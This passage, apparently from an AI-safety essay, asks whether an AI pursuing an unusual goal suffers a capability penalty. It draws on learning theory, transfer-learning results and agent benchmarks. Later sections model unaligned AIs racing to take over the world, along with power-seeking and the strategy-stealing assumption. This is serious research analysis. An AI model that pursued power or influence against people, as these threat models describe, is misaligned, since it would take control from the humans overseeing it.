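Goldblum and colleagues also found evidence that real tasks share this kind of simplicity. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and trained networks designed for computer vision on them. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks learned rules simple enough to guarantee much of their accuracy on new examples. The guarantee comes from a bound that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, limits a rule's expected error *R* on new cases:

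$$R\le\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *R̂* is the rule's error on *n* training examples and *K* is the length in bits of its description in a suitable code. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, a rule of 1,000 bits can do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new cases than in training. For a rule of 100,000 bits the margin is 59 points, which is too wide to be useful for most purposes.

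The bound doesn't depend on what the labels are for. If the rules for spotting a profitable flight and a late one are equally short, the same network can learn either, given enough examples. But having learned one doesn't mean it has learned the other. Simplicity explains why one learning method can serve many goals, whereas the convergence reply is that an agent's existing skills will serve them. If Zoellner is right, how hard it is to make an agent competent at a new goal depends largely on how easily it can learn again.

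*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a preference for simplicity is a substantive assumption about which models are good, and that it depends on the language used to measure simplicity. People also use "simplicity" for several properties, including small weights and short descriptions. Wentworth expects training on varied problems to favour general-purpose search because one compact procedure can replace many specialised ones. Ivan Vendrov, a commenter, objected that the usual training methods favour small weights, which needn't mean a short program. Thane Ruthenis gave a reason that avoids this dispute: agents often face situations for which they couldn't have memorised a response, and if failure is fatal, only those that can work out a new one survive.

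In reply to Zoellner, tailcalled pointed out that different Go games do share subtasks, such as reading ladders, a pattern in which one player chases the other's stones across the board. Programs for Go and for factoring are mostly distinct, as the common-subtasks view predicts. tailcalled thought that a program that recognised its task and then used the right specialist method would beat one that relied on simplicity. That may be true, but we would expect a collection of specialists if much of competence were not shared.

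Go and factoring differ in their environments as well as their goals, so comparing them is a poor test of entanglement. A fairer test would keep the game the same and change only the goal. A Go player who wanted to lose as many stones as possible would still benefit from reading ladders, but would have to relearn which positions are promising.

### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions instrumental convergence. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. On average, Sia values every possible world equally. Her values are as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and how much she values one world gives no information about how much she values another. Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer the first of any two actions as the second. This holds even if one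 action would bring her great resources, because she may dislike the worlds in which she has them.

He does find some biases when Sia has more options or makes several choices in a row. She is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance and actions that give her more choices later. In many cases she is also more likely to preserve her desires. In one of his examples, she can either keep her desires and choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them and certainly end up with *a*. If her values for the three results are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the best result is one she gets by keeping her desires.

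These biases don't add up to the usual list of convergent goals. A preference for having more choices later, for example, can conflict with survival. If Sia gets another choice each time she survives a round of Russian roulette, while the safe option ends the game, she is more likely to play than not.

Random desires are a very demanding test, much as the no-free-lunch theorems are, because most of them would follow no pattern that anyone could describe briefly. Yudkowsky's definition of convergence covers only tractable goals with short descriptions, and he suggests counting a strategy as convergent if about 90% of those goals call for it. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, and grants that training an agent for a task may well make it want to perform that task. The convergence reply can therefore be consistent with his theorem, but only as a claim about the goals agents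 are likely to have.

Gallow's other main point weakens the reply less than it weakens arguments about what AI will do. He distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

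The convergence reply depends only on the claim that skills are useful to an agent that has them, which is weaker than what a prediction of power-seeking requires, namely that agents would pursue power. If a developer has already trained a system to understand metallurgy, it doesn't matter whether a paperclip maximiser would have bothered to learn it. Whether an agent would pursue a skill matters more when the agent is trained for its goal from the start. Gallow gives the example of an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to develop advanced technology, and would probably never acquire the skills that, according to the reply, agents would share.

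Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. Information that takes no effort to get is useful for a similar reason, since an agent can always ignore it. This supports the idea that knowledge is useful for almost any goal, as long as storing and using it takes few resources.

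But agents with different goals can want different kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one will rule that one out, because its chance of success is then 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome will raise the probability of that outcome, because its chance of success is then 1/4 instead of 1/9. Over time, we might expect the first agent to become good at spotting disasters and the second at spotting rare opportunities. Tarsney expects convergence to be more predictive when agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let either agent get what it wants.

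*The Veto Variable* (2026), a more recent reply to Gallow, makes no assumption about how likely different goals are. It treats the possibility that humans will override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, but concedes that we can't make predictions from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. The convergence reply has the same gap, because we can know that a skill helps with most goals without knowing how much worse an agent would do without the skills that help with only one goal.

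### Goals the reply covers

The reply is most convincing for goals that require long projects in a familiar world and differ mainly in what the agent makes at the end. Examples are making paperclips, making diamonds, and reaching each of the three destinations in the maze. An agent that has already pursued many such goals will probably have learned heuristics that take the goal as an input, so it should need little extra learning to pursue another, however odd that goal seems to people.

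A goal is likely to be harder to pursue if it changes what counts as progress throughout the task, as when a walker has to visit every cell or a chess engine has to keep its pawns. Goals that forbid the usual methods can also be harder, as in Yudkowsky's example of making paperclips without using superconductors. An agent that has only ever pursued one goal may find even a similar one hard, because it may have stored answers where a more experienced agent would have learned a method. Shared skills give almost no help with goals that have no regularities to exploit, like Yudkowsky's cryptographic hash.

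Even when most skills carry over to a new goal, the missing ones can account for most of the time a project takes. Suppose a project has ten equally long stages, and an agent with a new goal has good heuristics for nine of them. If the tenth stage takes ten times as long without them, the project takes 1.9 times as long. If it takes a thousand times as long, as a deep search without its heuristic easily could, the project takes about a hundred times as long.

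## Whether general learning ability covers the cost of a new goal

A missing skill slows an agent down only until it learns the skill. So even if many heuristics are goal-specific, the disadvantage of a new goal depends on how easily the agent can replace them.

### A cost model

Suppose a developer spends *G* on an agent's general ability, which includes its knowledge of the world and its skill at learning, and then *c* to make it competent at each new goal. The alternative is to build a specialist from nothing for each goal, at a cost of *S* apiece. For *n* goals, the two approaches cost

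$$G+nc\qquad\text{and}\qquad nS$$

and the generalist is cheaper once *n* is greater than *G*/(*S* − *c*). If *G* is 1000, *c* is 10 and *S* is 200, in some unit of computing, that happens at the sixth goal.

| Number of goals | Generalist | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1010 | 200 |
| 5 | 1050 | 1000 |
| 6 | 1060 | 1200 |
| 100 | 2000 | 20,000 |

A developer who already has the generalist spends 10 to give it an unusual goal, about 1% of what the agent has cost so far. The figures are invented, but any *c* that is small compared with *G* leads to the same conclusion, which the price reading needs.

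The model would break if *c* grew quickly with the strangeness of the goal. If *c* doubled with each step away from familiar goals, it would reach 320 at the fifth step and 1280 at the seventh, more than all the agent's general ability. But when *c* is 320, a developer could build a specialist for 200 instead, provided the specialist would be as good, so *S* limits how much a strange goal can require. Strangeness becomes a limit only if *S* also rises, for example because the goal has no regularities for any learner to find.

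For ambitious goals, *S* is probably close to *G*. An agent that could fill a planet with paperclips would have to understand engineering, trade and human opponents, and a developer who built one from scratch would have to supply most of that knowledge. If *S* were 1010, the generalist would already require fewer resources at the second goal.

Learning also needs feedback. A chess engine that has to keep its pawns can count them at move sixty and try again, but an agent that wants people to admire its museum in a thousand years has no results to learn from, and increasing *c* won't provide any. Like Christiano's worry about goals that an agent can't check, this problem applies to ordinary goals as well as odd ones.

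### Goals made of the same ingredients

Reinforcement learning offers a case where researchers can prove something about *c*. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent whose environment stays the same while its rewards change. They describe each step the agent takes by a list of features *φ*, such as how much food and water it yields, and write the reward as a weighted sum:

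$$r(s,a,s')=\phi(s,a,s')\cdot w$$

The weights *w* represent the goal. An animal gives more weight to food when it is hungry and to water when it is thirsty. A factory's weights could be the prices of its products, which can change while the production line stays the same.

The agent then learns its successor features *ψ<sup>π</sup>*(*s*, *a*), the discounted amount of each feature that it can expect to collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows policy *π* afterwards. The value of the action is

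$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

Suppose heading for the orchard yields 8 units of food and 1 of water, and heading for the river yields 2 of food and 6 of water. A hungry animal that weights food at 1 and water at 0 scores the orchard at 8 and the river at 2. A thirsty one with the weights reversed scores them at 1 and 6. When the animal's wants change, it only has to multiply the same yields by the new weights.

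As with the successor representation, though, the new values are for old policies, which may no longer be the best. Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by having the agent store several policies. In each situation, the agent estimates the value under the new goal of taking each possible action and then following each stored policy, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. They prove that, apart from errors in these estimates, the agent does at least as well as it would with any one stored policy, and it can do better by combining them.

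Their second theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy for a new goal *i*:

$$Q_i^{*}(s,a)-Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert+\epsilon\Bigr)$$

Here *φ*<sub>max</sub> is the maximum size of the features, *ε* is the error in the agent's estimates, and the term with the minimum is the distance from the new goal's weights to those of the nearest goal the agent has trained on. The agent may lose more when the new goal is further from its training goals.

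Suppose the estimates are perfect, the discount *γ* is 0.9, and features and weights have a size of at most 1. The agent's total reward must then lie between −10 and 10. If the nearest trained goal is 0.1 away from the new one, the agent loses at most 2. At a distance of 1, the bound is 20, which is the full width of the reward range, so any policy satisfies it.

An agent could train on more goals so that any new goal is close to one it has already trained on. With three features, it would need at least 400 trained goals to have one within 0.1 of every set of weights of length 1. With ten features, it would need more than seven billion. Covering every goal this way takes a lot of training even when the agent has the right features, but the bound describes the worst case, and an agent may do much better.

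In experiments by Barreto and colleagues, agents reused what they had learned when their goals changed. In one, an agent moved through four rooms picking up objects of three kinds, and the rewards for each kind changed 250 times. Agents with successor features earned on average more than twice as much as agents that reused old policies in a simpler way. In another, a simulated robot arm trained on four target positions also got better at reaching eight others. But the researchers had defined the features as distances to all twelve targets, so the new goals were combinations of features the arm already had.

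The span of the features is the set of goals that some choice of weights can express. The theorem guarantees nothing for goals outside it. An animal with features only for food and water has no weights for wanting to stay dry, and two routes with the same food and water could differ completely in how wet they leave it. Barreto and colleagues point out that adding a feature equal to a reward brings that reward into the span. But the agent has no stored predictions about the new feature, so it has to learn them, and the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes.

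Most conceivable goals are outside the span of the features. In a world with 1000 states and 50 independent features, a goal that assigns each state a random reward has on average 5% of its squared length inside the span. Goals that people choose or that training produces are presumably far less random.

Newer agents bring *c* close to zero for goals inside the span of their learned features. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes agents that train without any rewards. When someone specifies a reward, the agent finds the weights by linear regression and already has a policy for them, so it needs no further learning or planning. The guarantee in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) requires the reward to be in that span, although *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such agents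 as producing near-optimal policies for any reward function, which is their aim.

The best choice of features may not depend much on which goals the agent will later be given. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, worked out the best features for three kinds of goals that needn't lie in the span of the features: reaching a random state, collecting random rewards spread over every state, and collecting a few scattered rewards. The same features were best for all three. This favours the view that entanglement only makes new goals harder to adopt, because one preparation suits very different goals. But the proof assumes that the agent stays close to an existing way of behaving, which a very unusual goal might not allow, and the best features for a goal can still work poorly.

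### Preparing for every reward

An agent can avoid depending on a choice of features by exploring the whole environment before it has a goal, as in the work of Jin and colleagues. With *m* states, *k* actions, episodes of *H* steps and a permitted loss of *ε*, the numbers of episodes it takes to prepare for every reward and to learn a single known one are, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{m^2k\,\mathrm{poly}(H)}{\epsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{mkH^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

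where poly(*H*) stands for some power of *H*.

Their algorithm makes each state the goal in turn, rewards the agent only for reaching it, and keeps the policies the agent learns. It then has the agent follow policies picked at random from this collection, records what happens, and uses the records to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state. After that, the agent can plan for any reward, even one picked by an adversary, without collecting more data.

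In the cost model, exploration is *G* and planning is *c*. If there are 1000 states and we ignore the powers of *H*, exploring for every reward takes about as many episodes as learning 1000 rewards one at a time. Exploring for every reward would then start to save episodes around the thousandth goal, not the sixth. The saving starts much sooner in a world with more structure. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites an algorithm for environments that depend linearly on *d* known features, where the number of episodes grows with *d*<sup>3</sup> and not with the number of states. With ten features, the algorithm would need the same number of episodes in a world of a thousand states as in one of a billion.

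A strange goal can still take very many episodes to learn if it depends on an outcome that is rarely achievable. Jin and colleagues' algorithm neglects states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, because such states hardly affect the total reward when every reward is between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent cares only about an outcome that even the best policy achieves once in a thousand attempts. If the permitted loss is 1/100, an agent that does nothing counts as near-optimal. Reducing the permitted loss to 1/10,000 would fix this but require about 10,000 times as many episodes. The difficulty comes from the outcome's rarity, so a goal that everyone approved of would be just as hard to learn if its outcome were equally rare.

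### Why competence at many goals requires a world model

Jin and colleagues designed their agent to build a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at enough goals has one, whether or not anyone designed it to.

They consider goals that an agent achieves by completing one of several alternative sequences of subgoals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. An agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

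The proof extracts the world model by giving the agent choices. Suppose a stiff door opens with some unknown probability when a robot pushes it. An investigator gives the robot a goal that it can meet either by raising its left arm and then opening the door at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or by raising its right arm and then opening it more than *k* times. The first arm it raises shows which result it treats as more likely. The investigator repeats this with increasing values of *k*. If the robot changes arms when *k* reaches 30, the door must open about 30% of the time. A robot whose policy didn't reflect this probability would keep choosing the wrong arm and fail too often to count as competent.

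If the true probability of a transition is *P* and the extracted estimate is *P̂*, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$\lvert\hat P-P\rvert\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of one half, an agent with a failure rate *δ* of 10% at depth 101 must have a model accurate to within 7.5 percentage points. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1001 needs roughly the same accuracy. The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents don't need a world model.

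An agent with many goals, unlike one with a single reward, can't get by with a badly wrong model of the world. Richens and colleagues' proof uses only a small set of simple goals, yet a model accurate enough for those contains what the agent needs, in principle, to plan for any well-defined objective. Training on ordinary goals can therefore give an agent the knowledge it would need for a strange one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can only partly observe.

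But a world model is not a set of heuristics, as the example of Stockfish shows. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The model can also miss rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 101 allows an error almost five times as large as the probability, so a goal that depends on such transitions may still require a lot of learning.

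### Goals given as text

Language models make a new goal easy to specify because they take goals as text. The developer has already done the work *G* by training the model on an enormous amount of writing, and a user does the work *c* by typing a few sentences. An agent trained to reach one fountain might never learn to treat its destination as an input, but a language model has to learn to take its goal from the text, since the same network may have to continue texts as different as a recipe and a ransom note.

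One commenter on Millidge's argument about orthogonality holds that these models have a limited form of it, in that they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which is roughly any goal a person might have. The commenter thinks this is most true before developers add reinforcement learning that rewards results, and guesses that it remains partly true afterward.

This would already cover many goals, probably including maximising paperclips, since people have been writing about that for years. It would leave out goals that nobody has described, and for those the model would have to rely on its ability to learn. A model may also be able to continue a text about a goal without being good at achieving it. For example, it may have read many stories about bank robbers without learning to open a safe.

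An instruction also doesn't replace any values the model acquired in training. Following one is more like doing a job for an employer than having a new final goal. A developer would have to train the model further to change its values.

A language model can also help another agent learn a new goal by supplying the feedback that the goal lacks. *RF-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes reward functions from a task description. Its developers worried that the language model might already know the usual rewards for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, so they invented two tasks. The robot had to lie on its back with its feet in the air in one task, and patrol and return in the other.

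| Feedback during training | Lie on its back | Patrol and return |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final test of success | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Reward written by a language model, earlier method (Eureka) | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Reward written by a language model, RF-Agent | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The robot and the goals were the same in every row. A robot that learns only whether it is already on its back gets little useful feedback until it ends up there by accident, whereas a good reward function also rewards it for getting closer. A lack of useful feedback can therefore make a simple goal almost unlearnable. A language model can often fix this if it can identify what counts as progress, though here somebody still had to define the final test.

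### How well agents learn unfamiliar objectives

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the best agents learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, often by turning them into familiar ones. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six coding agents ordinary programming problems to solve in four deliberately awkward languages. Average scores ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4. In the hardest languages, the strongest agents wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly.

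When Sharma and colleagues forbade this in a language called Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. So the agents had found a way to keep using their old heuristics and had hardly developed new ones. This takes little effort when such a way exists, but may be no help when it doesn't.

Written advice on the method did little to help weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the advice, but 64 when it also had a small library of working Python tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only seven even with the library. An agent can thus pass some goal-specific competence to another as software, so that the second agent has less to learn, but the second agent needs enough general ability to use it.

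In other tests the old heuristics mislead the agent. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 text games with hidden rules, many of which contradict common sense. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. The agents knew the goal and the available actions, and had five or ten attempts to work out the rules with no change to their weights. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average peak score of 80.1, compared with 84.3 for the best human player and 75.1 for the top five. Averaged over all attempts, it scored 61.0 and the best human scored 53.5.

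The agents' remaining mistakes look like entanglement on a small scale. In a game about making gems, after one combination failed, an agent adopted a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Agents tended to stop exploring once something partly worked. With the model Kimi K3, keeping a full record of earlier attempts worked better than any of the methods that condensed them into lessons. Li and colleagues suggest that the record keeps the evidence available when an agent has to revise its conclusions. With Claude Opus 5, however, two of the condensing methods reached higher peak scores than the full record.

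Learning how an environment works before learning to win in it seems to help too. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), language-model agents that first acquired an internal world model did better in later reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks. Giving agents an extra reward for predicting the environment while they learned the task was less effective, possibly because the extra reward interfered with the task instead of producing reusable knowledge.

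ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which the agent must work out both the rules and the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It did this by writing down each game's mechanics as a compact set of logical rules and planning with them, which is roughly what we would expect if competence at many goals requires a world model.

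The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% also shows that *c* can depend on things unrelated to the goal. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found the same with an older model, GPT-5.6, which scored three times as high once it could retain its reasoning and compress long histories.

These results count against a version of the limit reading on which agents can be competent only at objectives close to those they trained on. They are weaker evidence about very strange goals, because sorting a list in Brainfuck is an ordinary goal with unusual means, and ARC-AGI-3's designers built its games from basic notions people share and checked that humans could solve them all. To measure how *c* grows, researchers would have to keep the environment fixed and give agents increasingly strange goals, with equally good feedback for each.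 The robot on its back is a small step in that direction, though stranger goals are easy to think of.

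## Whether an AI with a capability penalty would still be superhuman

An AI with an unusual goal may still be far more capable than any person, even if relearning never quite closes the gap and it always does somewhat worse than the best AI built with equal resources for a usual goal. It would have no such advantage over a rival AI without the penalty, because it would start out less capable than that rival.

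### Yudkowsky and Christiano on efficiency

One way to measure the penalty is by cognitive efficiency, which Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed in the comments on Arbital. Christiano's standard is stricter than Yudkowsky's 95% test because it requires efficiency to approach 100% as agents become more sophisticated. A paperclip maximiser that stayed at 96% efficiency however sophisticated it became would pass Yudkowsky's test and fail Christiano's. If the shortfall came from a fixed amount of extra work, it would shrink as a share of the agent's total work as that total grew, and the agent would eventually pass both.

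Christiano thought a 5% loss would be regrettable but far from catastrophic. The AI he and Yudkowsky had in mind here was one with human values, since Christiano considered those likelier than paperclips to carry a penalty. His model of two projects racing to take over the world also covers larger losses, although he worked out only the case of 5%. If productivity has a log-normal distribution, with luck typically doubling or halving it at most, a project with efficiency *e* beats a fully efficient one with probability

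$$P(\text{win})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln e}{\sqrt2\,\ln 2}\right)$$

where *Φ*(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

| Efficiency | Chance of winning the race |
|---|---|
| 95% | 48% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 0.0001% | Practically zero |

Christiano added that a small handicap matters more in a longer race if the luck averages out. If luck varies independently across a hundred stages and the average decides the race, the project with 95% efficiency wins 30% of the time instead of 48%. More competitors also make the handicap worse. Among ten otherwise equal projects, its chance of winning falls from 10% to about 8.9%, a loss of more than a tenth. Taking his other views into account, he put the overall loss from a 5% penalty at perhaps tenths of a percent, and hoped that even a little coordination would avoid it.

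He worried more about how people estimate efficiency. He thought it was easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%. He therefore preferred to aim for nearly 100% efficiency unless that turned out to be impossible. This is a good reason for researchers to set a strict standard, but it isn't evidence that the penalty for an unusual goal is large.

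### Losing 200 points at chess

Chess makes it easy to compare a penalty against people with a penalty against other machines, because both play the same game. The Elo system rates players by their results. If two players have ratings *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*, the first can expect to score

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 200 points below an opponent scores about 0.24. That needn't mean winning 24 games in a hundred, since drawing 48 and losing 52 gives the same score.

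Magnus Carlsen was still the top-rated human in September 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Lichess' *Total Chess Pilot 2026* (2026) reports that he remained number one in November, though his live rating had fallen to a 15-year low. His rating peaked at 2882 in 2014. Computer chess lists rate the strongest engines above 3500, but those ratings come from games between programs, so they aren't strictly comparable with human ones. The table uses 2850 for the best human and 3500 for an engine without a penalty.

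| Penalty in points | Engine's score against the best human | Engine's score against an equal without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 200 | 93% | 24% |
| 400 | 81% | 9% |
| 650 | 50% | 2% |

With a 200-point penalty, the engine does hardly any worse against people, but against an identical engine without the penalty, it scores less than a third as much as its opponent. It would have to lose 650 points to fall to the level of the best human.

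How much capability an AI can lose and still be superhuman depends on how far an AI could exceed human performance at the task. No AI can exceed it at noughts and crosses, since many people already play perfectly. Nobody knows how far an AI could exceed it at running a company or winning a war.

The human baseline also depends on the task. Nobody has spent a lifetime learning to keep as many pawns as possible until move sixty, so people would have to relearn much of their chess too. An engine could be much worse at keeping pawns than at winning and still beat every human at both. But if an AI with an odd goal came into conflict with people, they would compete over things like money, computers and security, where people have plenty of practice. The AI's success would then depend on the penalty to skills that serve many goals. If most competence is goal-general, that penalty should be smaller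 than the penalty on the odd goal itself.

### A penalty measured in months

Because AI is improving quickly, we can also express a penalty as a delay. The evaluator METR measures AI progress by time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the AI is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. On METR's largely software tasks, time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, or doubled about every 3.6 months.

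If a penalty divides an AI's time horizon by *k*, the AI needs log<sub>2</sub> *k* doublings to make up for it. The delay in months is

$$3.6\times\log_2 k$$

A tenfold penalty therefore amounts to about 12 months of progress, and a hundredfold penalty to about 24. A 5% shorter horizon would amount to about eight days.

This assumes that progress continues at the same rate with or without the penalty. Doubling times averaged over longer periods would give longer delays. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over its whole data set and 130.8 days since 2023, so a tenfold penalty would mean a delay of about 21 or 14 months. The doubling-time estimates seem fairly stable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every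 version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would leave the delay unchanged.

The conversion also treats every tenfold difference in time horizon as equally hard to make up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty for AIs hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of the time humans need. The conversion is therefore more reasonable for AIs that can already do tasks of several hours.

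It is less clear whether this holds outside software. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and found that AIs did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. By the same formula, making up those gaps would take 18 and 19 months, so moving from benchmarks to real work can shorten an AI's horizon more than a tenfold penalty would. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. If so, making up a tenfold penalty on that kind of work would take longer than a year. Epoch AI warns that progress may not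 have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check as it has in coding and mathematics, which matters for a goal that offers little feedback.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the AI only reaches the level its rivals were at earlier. If its rivals have a horizon of 30 hours, an AI with a tenfold penalty would have a horizon of three hours. A year later it would reach 30 hours, but its rivals would by then be at 300.

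The gap could also widen, because AIs increasingly help to develop their successors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. A developer whose AI was worse at research might benefit less. If that AI's horizon doubled every 4 months while a rival's doubled every 3.6, a tenfold gap would grow to twentyfold in three years.

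A shorter horizon needn't make an AI worse than people at the tasks it can do. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, and a developer can run many copies at once. An AI that could handle only three-hour tasks might do far more of them in a day than any human team, but it would struggle with projects that can't be divided into tasks that short.

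### How large the penalty might be

These calculations don't show how large a penalty to expect. Mark Xu, who proposed the example of a retargeted Stockfish, expects one much worse than a factor of ten. He compares it to a contest in which "I only had support vector machines and you had SGD". A support vector machine is an older learning method that sorts examples by finding a boundary between them. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, trains modern neural networks by adjusting their weights in many small steps. Nobody has built anything like a modern language model out of support vector machines, and ten times as much computing power wouldn't change that.

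Xu's opponent replied that AIs capable enough to be dangerous would have to generalise well, so their abilities should carry over to other tasks. The specialised systems that best fit Xu's argument would therefore not be the ones that pose most of the risk. Xu answered that a general agent can still be much better at some things than others. For example, people can in principle devote themselves to making large cubes of iron, but they find it much easier to pursue status.

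People are worse at making large iron objects than at seeking status, but their general intelligence still lets them make such objects, which no other animal can do. Xu's example therefore shows how an agent could have a substantial capability penalty and still be superhuman. The penalty would be a problem only if the agent had to compete with others that didn't have it.

His opponent came to think that their real disagreement was about how much competition there would be. Xu seemed to be imagining fierce competition, in which AIs redirected towards human values would lose to AIs still pursuing the goals they had trained for, while his opponent expected less. With good enough tools for finding and changing the goals inside AIs, the opponent argued, people could probably redirect all the relevant ones, which would serve human values inefficiently but "well enough to save the day". If every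 AI carried the same penalty, none would have an advantage over the others. Xu replied that with a gap as large as he had in mind, even moderate competition would matter a great deal.

The comparison with support vector machines seems too pessimistic for a goal that a developer can measure. Redirecting an AI may make some of what it learned useless, but the developer can still use gradient descent to train it for the new goal. The comparison fits better when the goal can't be measured. Xu points out that people can easily build powerful systems that optimise measurable rewards but don't know how to do the same for human values. An AI that adopted those values would have the same difficulty when it built specialised tools. Its penalty would then come from a lack of feedback rather than from outdated training methods, and a paperclip maximiser, which can count paperclips, might not have that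 penalty.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a reason to expect the penalty to be small where competition is fiercest. The name comes from game theory. In some games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy.

Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence. An unaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what people want, and flexible influence is influence that the humans can decide how to use later. For example, if the AI makes money by trading, an aligned AI can make the same trades and put the profits in a different bank account.

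He took the idea from an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans divide into 99 groups that are each as effective as the AI, then by symmetry they should end up with 99% of the influence. We can add a penalty by supposing that each group is only a fraction *e* as effective, and that influence is proportional to resources times effectiveness. The human share is then

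$$\frac{99e}{99e+1}$$

With *e* at 95%, humans keep 98.9% of the influence. At 10% they keep 91%, and at 1% they keep just under half. A majority can therefore withstand a penalty that would be ruinous if both sides had equal resources. This would change if the penalty slowed growth. If the humans' resources grew at half the AI's rate, the AI would catch up after its own resources had doubled about 13 times.

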